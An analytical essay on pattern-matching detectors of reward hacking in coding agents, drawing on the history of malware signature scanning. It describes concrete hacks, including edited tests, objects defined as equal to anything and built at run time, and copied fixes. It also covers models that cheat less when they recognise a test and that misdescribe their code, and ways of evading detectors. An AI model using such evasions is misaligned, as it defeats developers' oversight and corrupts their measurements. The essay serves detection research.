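# Pattern-matching detectors of reward hacking in coding agents, and what malware detection predicts about them

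## Signatures, behavioural detection and reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score or reward without accomplishing the intended task. In coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own, it usually means making tests pass without doing the work the tests are meant to check. One of the detection methods that requires the fewest resources is a list of rules that match suspicious code or commands, such as an edit to a test file or a search through parts of the disk where an answer might be stored.

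Antivirus software began with the same idea. A scanner compared each file with a list of signatures, which are fixed patterns of bytes, text or code structure that count as signs of a known bad program. Malware writers responded by changing the form of their programs while keeping the effect. A coding agent has no malware writer behind it, but its training process repeatedly favours whatever scores well. The history of malware detection may therefore help predict how well rule-based detectors of reward hacking will work over time, to the extent that the two cases are alike.

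### How test results become a reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model, which takes in text and returns text, and a harness, the ordinary program around it. The harness sends the model a task and a set of tools. The model replies with a request, such as reading a file or running a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its reasoning, commands, edits and results.

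To train the model, developers need many tasks that a machine can grade. They usually mine them from public software repositories, pairing each issue with its fix. Each training environment contains the repository as it stood before the fix, the text of the issue, and tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. When the agent finishes, the tests run on its work and produce a score, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

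Reinforcement learning uses the differences between those numbers. The model often attempts the same task several times. If two of eight attempts pass, the update to the model's weights makes the choices in those two more likely and the choices in the other six less likely. A task that the model always solves, or always fails, teaches it little, so Gui looked for tasks at the edge of what current models can do, where the reward varied from run to run. The update doesn't depend on how an attempt passed. Gui writes that training reinforces a behaviour that satisfies the reward and violates its intent "just as it would reinforce a real solution".

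Passing the tests is thus a proxy for what the developers want, which is working code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, groups it with other proxies in machine learning, such as user ratings that stand in for helpful conversation. An agent can pass the tests without solving the problem itself. It can alter or delete tests, write special cases for the exact inputs that the tests use, or make the program exit early with a success status. It can also copy the real fix from the repository's later history, if whoever built the environment forgot to remove it.

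Developers often check solutions with held-out tests, which the agent never sees, to find out whether a program works beyond the visible tests. These tests will usually expose a program full of special cases, but not a copied fix, because a copied fix works. The coding-tool company Cursor took another approach and ran the same models on a standard harness and a stricter one. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, passed 91.16% of the tests on the standard harness and 82.03% on the stricter one. Cursor wrote of a similar gap in its own model that the standard score mixed coding ability with access to known fixes.

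NIST, the US standards agency, argued in late 2025 that the validity of a measurement depends only on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. An unintended solution invalidates the measurement even if no instruction forbade it.

### A puzzle, a hack and a rule

A small example will define the remaining terms. Suppose a Python puzzle requires a number with a certain property, and such numbers are hard to find. A short checking program works out what the right answer must satisfy and ends by testing whether the submitted object equals a certain value. If the test returns true, the agent earns a reward of 1.

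Python lets programmers create new kinds of object and define what "equal" means for each. This is useful in a class for fractions, for example, where one half and two quarters should count as equal. But a programmer can also define an object that counts as equal to anything. If a check tests whether an agent's answer equals the correct number, the agent can submit such an object and collect the reward without finding the number.

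A developer who reads a few such trajectories might write a rule that flags any submission that declares a class with its own definition of equality. The pattern in that rule is a signature, and the program that applies it is a syntactic detector, which checks the form of code or commands without running them. Crude syntactic detectors search for strings of characters. Better ones parse the code into its grammatical structure, so spacing and variable names don't affect the match. A serious rule set for such puzzles would contain many other patterns.

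But Python also lets a program create a new kind of object while it runs, instead of declaring it in the source text. An object made this way behaves identically in comparisons, but the source lacks the declaration that the rule looks for, so the agent receives its reward of 1 and the rule does not fire. This is evasion, a change that makes a detector less likely to fire while the unwanted behaviour continues. Evasion here does not imply intent, since a model might produce the second form by chance.

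Behavioural detection judges a program or agent by what it does when it runs, or by the effects it has. For this puzzle, a behavioural detector could compare the submitted object with a few values it should not equal. An honest answer would fail those comparisons, and both forms of the hack would pass them, because both have the effect that makes them hacks. But somebody has to run the code, and the check covers only the effect its designer thought of. A submission that tampered with the checking program and returned an ordinary number would get through.

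A detector's precision is the share of flagged cases that are hacks. Its recall is the share of hacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. The table shows how the rule performs on 1,000 imaginary submissions to the puzzle, 900 honest and 100 hacks, for two mixtures of hacks. Nine of the honest submissions define equality for a good reason.

| | Mostly declared in the text | Mostly assembled at run time |
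|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the rule can match | 80 | 10 |
| Hacks that it cannot match | 20 | 90 |
| Honest submissions flagged | 9 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Precision | 90% | 53% |
| Recall | 80% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |

The rule and its false positive rate are the same in both columns, but recall has fallen sharply. The false positive rate is the easiest of the three figures for a developer to check, because it needs only honest code. To notice the fall in recall, the developer would need another way of finding the hacks that the rule misses. Evasion lowers precision, but precision also falls when hacks are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 submissions were hacks, 8 of them in the declared form, a 1% false positive rate would produce about ten false alarms for eight correct detections.

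### Form and effect in real trajectories

A monitor is any detector that scores an agent's output, actions, reasoning or internal activations for reward hacking. Besides syntactic detectors, the main kinds are the LLM judge, a language model prompted to act as a monitor, and the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations as it works. Neither can be neatly classified as detecting form or detecting behaviour. An LLM judge reads text, as a syntactic detector does, but it can recognise a hack whose wording nobody specified in advance.

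*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three checks on programming problems where hacking was easy: held-out tests, LLM judges, and a check for edits to the test files. The judges worked very well in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. The edit check is the closest of the three to a signature, though it detects a change to a file rather than the command that caused it.

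Commands are harder to classify than puzzle submissions, because a model can use the same command honestly or to cheat. Gui ran coding models on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network and with all later history removed from the repository. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. The searches began with the repository's history, moved to raw storage that engineers seldom touch, and ended with sweeps of the whole disk. But listing a repository's full history is also routine engineering, and Gui counted it as honest work even where it could reveal later commits, because finding those commits was not the command's purpose. A rule that matched only the command could not separate honest uses from dishonest ones.

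The same study is also somewhat encouraging for people who write detection rules. Different models used command sequences similar enough for Gui to sort them into named patterns, each listed with its typical commands. Such a catalogue is close to a set of signatures. However, the similarity was found in runs where nothing penalised agents for using those commands.

### How common reward hacking is

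According to Rogero's September 2026 overview, models increasingly cheat on tests, and more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. Rogero cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. Cursor used a model to audit 731 trajectories of the later Opus 4.8, and the auditing model classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution. Asking models not to cheat has not reliably helped. In a 2025 METR test, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Whether more capable models hack more *often* is unsettled, since the rate rises with capability on some of the benchmarks Rogero compares and falls on one.

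Some of the newest models cheat much less often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of early December 2026, the share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test.

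These figures are not directly comparable because they depend so much on the set-up. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found average hacking rates from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents. Adding a rule about valid solutions to the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, while the DeepSeek agent's rate, if anything, rose slightly. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke hacking and found attempts rare on the easier ones.

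A low rate can also mean that the model has recognised a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a few days' work that its author calls very tentative. peralice added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in that environment fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Some of the grader's flags on Fable 5.2 at first looked like false positives, but inspection showed that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. A monitor that trusted the description would have missed the hack.

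### Four uses of a detector

How much evasion matters depends on what a developer does with a flag.

The mildest use of detection is auditing after the fact. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight in around 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then announced that the conversion was complete. People can learn what happened from such an audit, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

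A detector can also have the harness refuse a suspicious command before it runs. In ordinary use, this constrains the agent without changing the model. During training, it also affects what the model learns, because trajectories that depended on the blocked command fail and those that reach the reward another way, honest or not, become more likely. Where agents share their work, refusing a hack may not stop it from spreading. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated when they could see a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

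Screening drops flagged trajectories from training, so the update pushes the model neither towards nor away from them. The model still learns as usual from every trajectory the detector did not flag. Penalising lowers the reward of flagged trajectories so that the update pushes the model away from them.

Blocking, screening and penalising can all shape what a model learns. Auditing alone cannot, although a developer who trains several models and releases the one with the cleanest audit is also applying selection, more slowly. Suppose that a flagged submission in the puzzle earns 0. The declared form of the hack then earns nothing, while the form assembled at run time and an honest solution each still earn 1. If the model can seldom solve the puzzle honestly but sometimes produces the run-time form, most of the rewarded trajectories will be hacks that the rule cannot match, and training will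 move the mixture toward the right-hand column of the table. If the model never produces the run-time form, training can reinforce only the honest solutions, however few there are.

Rogero notes that building monitors of a model's written reasoning into the training signal can produce obfuscation, in which the model keeps hacking but the visible evidence no longer reflects it. Optimisation pressure is repeated selection or training that favours whatever scores well, including whatever escapes a monitor. Nearly all accuracy figures for detectors come from agents that have not yet been under this pressure, so they don't establish whether a detector that works today will keep working once agents are selected for passing it.

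## What theory says a fixed pattern can and cannot guarantee

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) argues in four steps that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. He published the argument again in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

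1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always finishes, and it answers "yes" for viruses and "no" for everything else.
2. Imagine a program that contains a copy of this detector and begins by running it on its own text.
3. If the detector answers "yes", the program stops without infecting anything. If the detector answers "no", the program infects another file.
4. Either answer is wrong. A "yes" labels a program that infects nothing as a virus, and a "no" clears a program that infects.

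So a perfect detector cannot exist. This is true however the detector works, because the imagined program can contain a copy of any detector.

For each detector, the proof gives only one program that it gets wrong, and that program is different for each detector. An antivirus company could add that program to its list by hand. Cohen accepted this and wrote that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that circumvents it. His example was a virus that marks infected files with a fixed number in the first line. A scanner that looks for that number stops the virus but misses a copy that uses a different number.

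David Chess and Steve White, researchers at IBM, strengthened the result in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000). They described a single virus that rewrites part of itself whenever it spreads. For every possible detector, the virus has a form that contains that detector and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. Every detector therefore misjudges at least one form of this virus, even if it is allowed to raise false alarms about programs that carry other viruses. Cohen had written that every infection can be detected, which is true of a virus with a fixed form but not of one with unlimited forms.

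### From viruses to other behaviour

The mathematician Henry Rice had proved a more general theorem in the early 1950s. It concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend only on what a program does, rather than syntactic properties, such as containing a certain word. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

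Evans shows in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a perfect virus detector cannot exist. He adds an instruction that infects a file to the end of an arbitrary program. The combined program infects the file only if the original program stops, so a perfect detector could decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing had proved that no program can do this. The original program might itself infect files, so Evans first redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the disk. The same argument works if the added instruction does something else, such as returning an object that counts as equal to everything. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen team on rewards for coding agents, cites Rice's theorem to support its view that a perfect verifier is unrealistic.

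In the Python puzzle, a rule can decide without error whether a submission declares a class with its own definition of equality, because that is a syntactic property. But the developer wants to know whether the submitted object counts as equal to wrong answers, which is a semantic property. If the program creates the class at run time, the object can equal wrong answers even though the code contains no such declaration.

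Other reward hacks fall outside Rice's theorem. A fix that an agent copied from the repository's later history can match an honest fix character for character. No analysis of the code can distinguish the two, because they differ only in the agent's trajectory.

### What the proofs leave open

These results assume a computer with unlimited memory and time. Evans points out that a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so whether a program stops is decidable in principle, although even a tiny computer has far too many states to check. Test harnesses for coding agents normally impose a time limit, and a developer can find out whether a submission passes within ten seconds by running it for ten seconds. Undecidability therefore explains few of the everyday failures of reward-hack detectors. More often, a rule describes the wrong property or a check covers only some inputs.

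Also, the proofs rule out only detectors that have no false alarms and no misses. A detector can still catch every case by flagging everything. Cohen suggested accepting some errors of both kinds in exchange for a rule that is easy to compute, as antivirus companies do.

In a restricted setting, a simple rule can catch everything if it lists what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Suppose the rule accepts only a whole number written out in digits. An object with its own definition of equality then fails, whether the program declares its class in the text or creates it at run time. Recall for this hack is 100%, and no amount of training will lower it. The rule is still a syntactic detector, and it also rejects the nine honest submissions that define equality for a good reason, along with any honest submission that calculates the number instead of writing it out. Type checkers similarly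 reject some harmless programs to exclude a whole class of errors.

Cohen considered this trade-off for whole computer systems. A system that can only display files cannot spread a virus, but nobody could develop software on it. He also warned that cautious rules tend to make a system less and less usable. Tracking exactly how information flows between users takes too much computation, so a practical system has to overestimate the danger, and each overestimate blocks some harmless access. Coding agents need to write files and run commands, so a complete list of permitted actions would block much of their work. Such lists are more practical for narrow parts of a task, such as the format of an answer or the files an agent may edit.

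*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gets complete detection in another way, because its designers plant the hacks themselves. They follow a principle that Roth and colleagues had applied to other environments, where one planted hack was a hidden solution file and reading it counted as hacking. Every action passes through a layer of software they control, so they can check for each planted hack exactly. The guarantee covers only the planted hacks, so an agent that found another loophole in the same environment could use it without setting off any of these checks.

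Cohen and Evans appear to disagree about behavioural detection because they have different tasks in mind. Cohen argued that it is undecidable too, but his detector has to work out from a program's inputs whether they will trigger an infection. Evans writes that there is no theoretical reason why behavioural detectors could not be perfect, but is thinking of software that watches a program as it runs and interrupts a specified act, which requires no prediction.

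But someone still has to define the act, and the definition can include harmless cases. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is harmless, but it is a virus under Cohen's definition. Gui ran into the same problem with agents that listed a repository's history.

### Patterned and random errors

Developers usually measure a detector on a fixed collection of examples. Suppose a hack has ten forms, all equally common in the collection, and a rule matches nine of them, so its recall is 90%. If the agent later uses only the tenth form, the same rule's recall falls to 0%.

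This can happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training halves the frequency of the nine matched forms relative to the tenth. Recall would then fall from 90% to 53% after three rounds, 22% after five and less than 1% after ten.

Suppose instead the detector misses one hack in ten at random, whatever its form. All forms are then equally likely to escape detection, so training does not favour any form, and recall stays at 90%.

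*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in verifiers, the programs that mark answers right or wrong during training. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, so its errors are systematic.

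One study trained two small language models on sums with decimals, using a verifier whose errors it controlled. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and the model stopped improving well short of the level it reached with an accurate verifier. In another run, the verifier accepted anything containing the word "python". The model began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports accuracy of 0.6% with this flaw and 85.6% without it.

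The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a lopsided pattern of errors led to collapse, while a symmetrical pattern with a higher error rate led only to a plateau.

These experiments concern arithmetic, so they apply to reward-hack detectors by analogy, where a missed hack corresponds to a wrongly accepted answer. Even random errors can do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but another model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also finds that tolerance of noise depends on how finely the reward is graded and how robust the training algorithm is.

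It is hard to build a detector whose errors are random. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) simulated one by reversing correct labels at random, which requires already knowing the correct labels. A developer could come close by thoroughly checking a random sample of trajectories. If the check is reliable, the missed hacks are those outside the sample. But 90% recall would then require thoroughly checking 90% of all trajectories.

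### When a hack pays

Suppose a developer penalises flagged attempts. Let R be the reward for passing the tests and P the penalty for a flag. Let s be the share of honest attempts that solve the task, d the share of hacks that the detector flags, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags. If a hack always passes the tests, the average rewards are:

- for hacking, R − dP
- for honest work, sR − fP

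Hacking therefore pays better when

R(1 − s) > P(d − f).

The left side is the extra reward from passing tests that an honest attempt would have failed. The right side is the extra penalty for hacking. Only the difference between d and f matters, so a detector that flags every attempt does not deter hacking.

When the penalty equals the reward, honest work earns more reward on average only if the detection rate d is greater than 1 − s + f, where s is the share of tasks the model solves honestly and f is the false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 10%, the detector must catch more than 75% of hacks if the model solves 35% of tasks honestly, and more than 90% if it solves 20%. A detector that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be too weak for hard ones.

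We can check this arithmetic against the coding tasks used by Wong and colleagues. The reward is 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, with a penalty of 3 for a flag. With d = 0.9, hacking earns 0.5 + 3 − 2.7 = 0.8. With s = 0.35 and f = 0.1, honest work earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. Both match the published values, and the 0.5 doesn't affect the comparison because both strategies receive it. The paper describes the false positives as 10% of *correct* attempts, but that would give honest work about 1.45. The published 1.25 is right only if 10% of all honest attempts are penalized.

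The inequality uses a single number for d, which is reasonable only if errors are random. The table uses the same rewards to compare a detector that misses 10% of hacks at random with a rule that always misses one in ten forms of hack.

| Average reward | Random misses | One form always missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine matched forms | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The tenth form | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| All ten forms, equally common | 0.8 | 0.8 |
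| Honest work | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Both detectors have 90% recall, and under both the average hack earns less than honest work. But a model that finds the tenth form earns 3.5, almost three times as much as honest work. A larger penalty widens this gap, because it never falls on the tenth form but honest attempts still incur it through false positives.

A large penalty can also make honest work less rewarding than submitting a trivial program that compiles, fails the tests and raises no flag. Honest work earns more reward than the trivial program only if sR is greater than fP, which sets an upper limit on the penalty. Deterring hacks sets a lower limit, and a penalty can satisfy both only if f is less than s × d. With 90% detection and 10% false positives, no penalty makes honest work the highest-reward choice unless the model solves more than about 11% of tasks.

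Averages over many tasks can hide this problem, because training usually compares attempts at the same task. A model that solves 35% of tasks overall may have no chance at some of them. On those tasks s is zero, and if the penalty only equals the reward, hacking earns more reward than an honest attempt under any detector that makes mistakes. This fits Gui's observation that attempts to hack were rare on easier tasks.

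### Whether training finds the best-paying hack

A hack that would earn a high reward has no effect on training until the model produces it. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error exploitable only if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. In the arithmetic experiments, the models did not learn to exploit a flaw that rewarded them only half the time.

The size of a training run shows roughly what "often enough" means. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 256 attempts per step, or about 100,000 attempts. A form that initially appears once in a million attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in such a run. One that initially appears once in 10,000 attempts would appear about ten times even if training never reinforced it, and each rewarded appearance makes the next more likely.

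Chance therefore plays a part in whether a model learns to exploit a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. In five of ten runs, training collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. A developer who had seen only one of the other five runs might have concluded that the judge was safe.

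Training also doesn't always reach the strategy with the highest reward. In a medical task that Wong and colleagues designed, the model learned to agree with patients' mistaken suggestions, which earned half the reward of a correct answer. The model could earn the higher reward only if it was able to answer correctly.

The solve rate s also changes during training. If honest attempts succeed early and s rises from 20% to 35%, the detection rate needed to deter hacking falls from 90% to 75%. If the model starts hacking before that, it gets less practice at solving the tasks, and s may never reach 35%.

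## The malware record: signature scanning and programs that changed their form

Antivirus scanners made patterned errors too, and virus writers repeatedly exploited them between the late 1980s and the early 2000s.

### From fixed bytes to random decryptors

The earliest signatures were byte strings that analysts took from known viruses. A simple virus copied itself exactly, so a scanner could find it in every infected file by searching for one string.

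Encryption changed a virus's bytes but not its behavior. An encrypted virus keeps its body scrambled, and a short piece of code called a decryptor unscrambles it when the infected program starts. With a new key for each infection, the body looks different in every file. But the decryptor has to stay unencrypted so that the processor can run it. Every copy of Cascade, one of the first encrypted DOS viruses, had the same decryptor, so scanners could match that instead. Ször and Ferrie note in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a Symantec white paper, that such a match identifies the virus only approximately. The scanner can then decrypt the body to tell close variants apart.

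Virus writers next began to vary the decryptor. Some viruses used a fixed set of decryptors. The Windows virus Memorial, for example, could build 96. According to ITPro Today's *The Evolution of Virus Encryption* (2003), antivirus companies responded with wildcard signatures, in which some positions match any byte, and virus writers then made their decryptors random.

The 1260 virus, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990, is the first known example of polymorphic code. Each infection had a newly randomised decryptor, but the decrypted body was always the same. Antivirus companies eventually exposed the body with an emulator, a program that imitates a processor so that a suspicious file can run without affecting the real machine. The virus decrypts itself inside the emulator, and the scanner then searches the emulator's memory for a fixed string. This method runs the program, as behavioural detection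 does, but it still identifies the virus by a pattern of bytes.

Detection was unreliable at first. The Mutation Engine, from the early 1990s, was a ready-made component that gave a virus random decryptors. When Vesselin Bontchev tested scanners on viruses that used it, most missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Ször and Ferrie point out that a 10% miss rate can grow to 100% on a single computer. The owner replaces the flagged files from a backup, the virus infects the clean copies, and the scanner again misses a few. If the virus reinfects every clean file between scans and each scan misses a random 10% of the new infections, the share of files with an undetected infection reaches 65% after ten scans and 90% after 22, even though recall on new infections stays at 90%.

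Emulators later made most polymorphic viruses routine to detect. In 2001, Ször and Ferrie wrote that people in their field found them boring. A new one took weeks or months to write, but a researcher might need only minutes or a few days to detect it. Some viruses' supposedly random decryptors varied so little that a single wildcard signature caught them all.

### Viruses without a fixed body

An emulator helps only if the virus's body, or a long enough piece of it, appears in memory in the same form in every copy. Metamorphic viruses prevent this by rewriting the body itself at each infection. They replace instructions with equivalent ones, change their order or insert instructions that do nothing.

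The number of forms such a virus can take is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. The Ghost virus of 2000 shuffled its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. But the code within each subroutine stayed the same, so an ordinary search string could still find the virus. Regswap (1998) changed only which processor registers its instructions used, and a signature could use wildcards to skip those positions. Evol (2000) was harder to detect because it also rewrote the constant values in its code, and signatures based on those values stopped working after the third generation. Zperm (2000) never had a constant body in files or in memory, so no search string could detect it.

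Researchers then looked for more abstract patterns. Every copy of the Puron virus executed the same core instructions in the same order, with only filler between them, so a scanner could split the code into instructions, skip the filler and recognise the sequence. For a DOS virus called ACG, a scanner ran the code in an emulator and checked which values the virus passed to the operating system.

The Zmist virus took a program apart, inserted its own code and rebuilt the file. Its author released it in early 2001 with an article on undetectable viruses, a few months after Chess and White presented their proof that such a virus could exist. One sign of Zmist's encrypted form was a data section at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. Harmless compressed programs can show the same difference, so this rule raises false alarms. Ször and Ferrie write that perfect detection of a metamorphic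 virus would require reconstructing its essential instructions from each infected file, and that shortcuts often cause too many false positives.

*Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) described the Simile virus, released that March, as the latest product of this development. In *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*, Beaucamps later called it the most advanced metamorphic virus of its day. About 90% of its code served to rewrite the virus.

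### Packing

A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. Malware authors can therefore change nearly all the bytes of a file without writing a metamorphic virus. Scanners can still match the restored program, which stays the same, or the unpacking routine, much of which stays the same for a given packer. Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* describes how antivirus companies added emulators that unpack a file before scanning it, and criminals then added measures against emulators.

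Matching the packer is easier, but legitimate companies also pack their software to protect it from copying. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reported that, among files from a security company's customers over about three years, around 75% of the malicious ones were packed, but so were up to 50% of the harmless ones. The researchers also packed 613 ordinary Windows 10 programs with a commercial packer and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them as malicious.

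In the Python puzzle, the equivalent rule would flag every submission that creates a class at run time. It would catch the evasive form of the hack, but also every legitimate program that does the same.

### Commercial scanners and altered viruses

Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, measured how well three commercial scanners detected viruses whose form had been changed. They began with eight Visual Basic viruses that all three scanners recognised. A program then generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus by renaming variables, inserting code with no effect, rearranging the text while preserving the order of execution, or storing part of the code in encoded form. All the variants behaved the same way as the original virus.

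Renaming did little to hide malware from the scanners, and McAfee's caught almost every renamed variant. Rearranging and encoding worked much better. Encoded text is hard to match because the scanner must decode it first, but rearranged code is fairly easy to put back in order. Christodorescu and Jha concluded that scanners wrongly treated programs as if they run in the order they are written, although they credit Norton's scanner with resisting rearrangement.

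They also worked out which lines of each virus the scanners matched. The table gives each signature's length as a share of the virus, then the share of variants the scanner missed. They warn against using their results to rank the products.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 3%, missed 12% | 41%, missed 12% | 100%, missed 75% |
| Melissa | 100%, missed 87% | 100%, missed 100% | 23%, missed 5% |
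| Lucky2 | 6%, missed 85% | 100%, missed 100% | 22%, missed 53% |
| Yovp | 7%, missed 56% | 100%, missed 100% | 20%, missed 38% |

Five of the twelve signatures covered the whole virus, and these missed 92% of variants on average, while the seven shorter ones missed 37%. Christodorescu and Jha argue that longer signatures raise fewer false alarms but break more easily. These averages support the second claim, but among the seven shorter signatures, length does not predict the miss rate well. Norton's signature for Lucky2 was a single statement, the one the virus used to copy itself. It missed 85% of variants because, although copying is essential to a virus, the signature matched only one way of writing that step.

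Fixed patterns can also match text that does nothing. After the researchers typed the signatures into a draft of their paper, antivirus software on one of their computers flagged the document as infected and quarantined it.

Christodorescu and Jha recovered the signatures without seeing the scanners' code, by submitting altered copies of viruses and using only the verdicts. The number of submissions grew at most in proportion to the length of the signature times the logarithm of the length of the virus, so a one-line signature in a thousand-line program would take a few dozen submissions. Keeping a rule secret therefore gives limited protection if an adversary can query it freely. Training that penalizes flagged attempts also receives a verdict on every attempt, although it doesn't search for the rule systematically.

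### Matching meaning without running the program

A detector can try to match what code does instead of how it is written. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can for example trace where values come from and where they go. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) tested a research detector of this kind alongside four commercial scanners. The research detector looked for programs that request their own file name and then copy that file elsewhere. Changing registers or adding filler code would not prevent a match.

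The researchers altered three worms, two versions of MyDoom and one of Klez. They mainly replaced fixed values in the code with calculations that always give the same result but are hard to work out without running them. The research detector recognised all three originals but none of the altered worms. In the altered worms, it could no longer follow the path of execution, identify operating system calls or confirm that the copied file was the program's own.

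Two of the commercial scanners also missed all three altered worms, and the other two missed one each. Those two did better because they matched bytes in the worms' stored data, which the alterations hadn't changed. When Moser and colleagues overwrote the bytes that McAfee's scanner used, the scanner stopped recognising even the worms whose code they hadn't altered. The cruder signatures had outperformed the sophisticated detector only because the original alterations targeted the worms' code instead of their stored data.

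Moser and colleagues also designed a version in which finding the hidden values exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Unlike undecidability, this obstacle applies to programs of finite size. The alterations made Linux programs 237% larger on average and slowed processor-intensive programs by about 50%, which few malware authors would mind. Three worms are a small sample, and the researchers tested only one such detector directly. But the result shows that a detector looking for the right act can still fail because it has to infer that act from the code. The researchers recommended observing programs as they run.

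### Classifiers trained on examples

Many newer antivirus products choose their patterns with machine learning instead of relying on an analyst. A classifier learns from thousands of malicious and harmless files which features separate the two. Aghakhani and colleagues tested how such classifiers handle packing. They collected 50,724 real programs and repacked them with nine existing packers and one of their own, for a total of 392,168 files. Their classifiers could use 56,543 features, all available without running the program, such as short byte sequences, the functions a program imports and the sizes of its sections.

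A classifier trained on packed malware but no packed harmless programs wrongly flagged 2.6% of unpacked harmless programs and 23.4% of packed ones. In another test, the harmless programs in the training data used one set of packers and the malware used another. When the researchers then swapped the sets, accuracy was at most 12.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the classifier had learned to identify the packer.

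The classifier did better when the harmless and malicious programs in its training data used the same mixture of packers. It then wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless files and missed about 11% of malicious ones. Most packers leave traces of the original file, such as parts of its headers, and the classifier could use these even though they don't necessarily reveal what the program does. On files from a packer absent from its training data, however, its false positive rate ranged from 5% to 83%, depending on the packer. A classifier trained only on the laboratory's packed files missed about 42% of packed malware from the wild.

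These failures occurred without anyone trying to defeat the classifier. The researchers then tried to defeat a carefully trained classifier by adding material common in harmless programs to the 2,494 malicious files it had detected, without changing what the malware did. The classifier classified 2,483 of the altered files as harmless.

Six commercial engines that used machine learning without running the file could barely distinguish malicious packed programs from harmless ones. For each packer, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files, and the engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless ones. The published error rates imply that, for every engine and every packer, the share of malicious files flagged was within two percentage points of the share of harmless files flagged. A penalty for reward hacking based on verdicts like these would not deter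 it, because honest solutions would be penalized about as often as hacks. Researchers also use VirusTotal's verdicts to label training data, which can pass the same errors on to new classifiers.

### The continuing use of signatures

Antivirus companies kept using signatures despite this. Aghakhani and colleagues describe most products as combining a signature detector with a broader classifier, and write that signatures find similar versions of known malware with a low error rate. The difficulty is the number of new files. VirusTotal was receiving more than 680,000 a day, though some of these were old malware that had been repacked.

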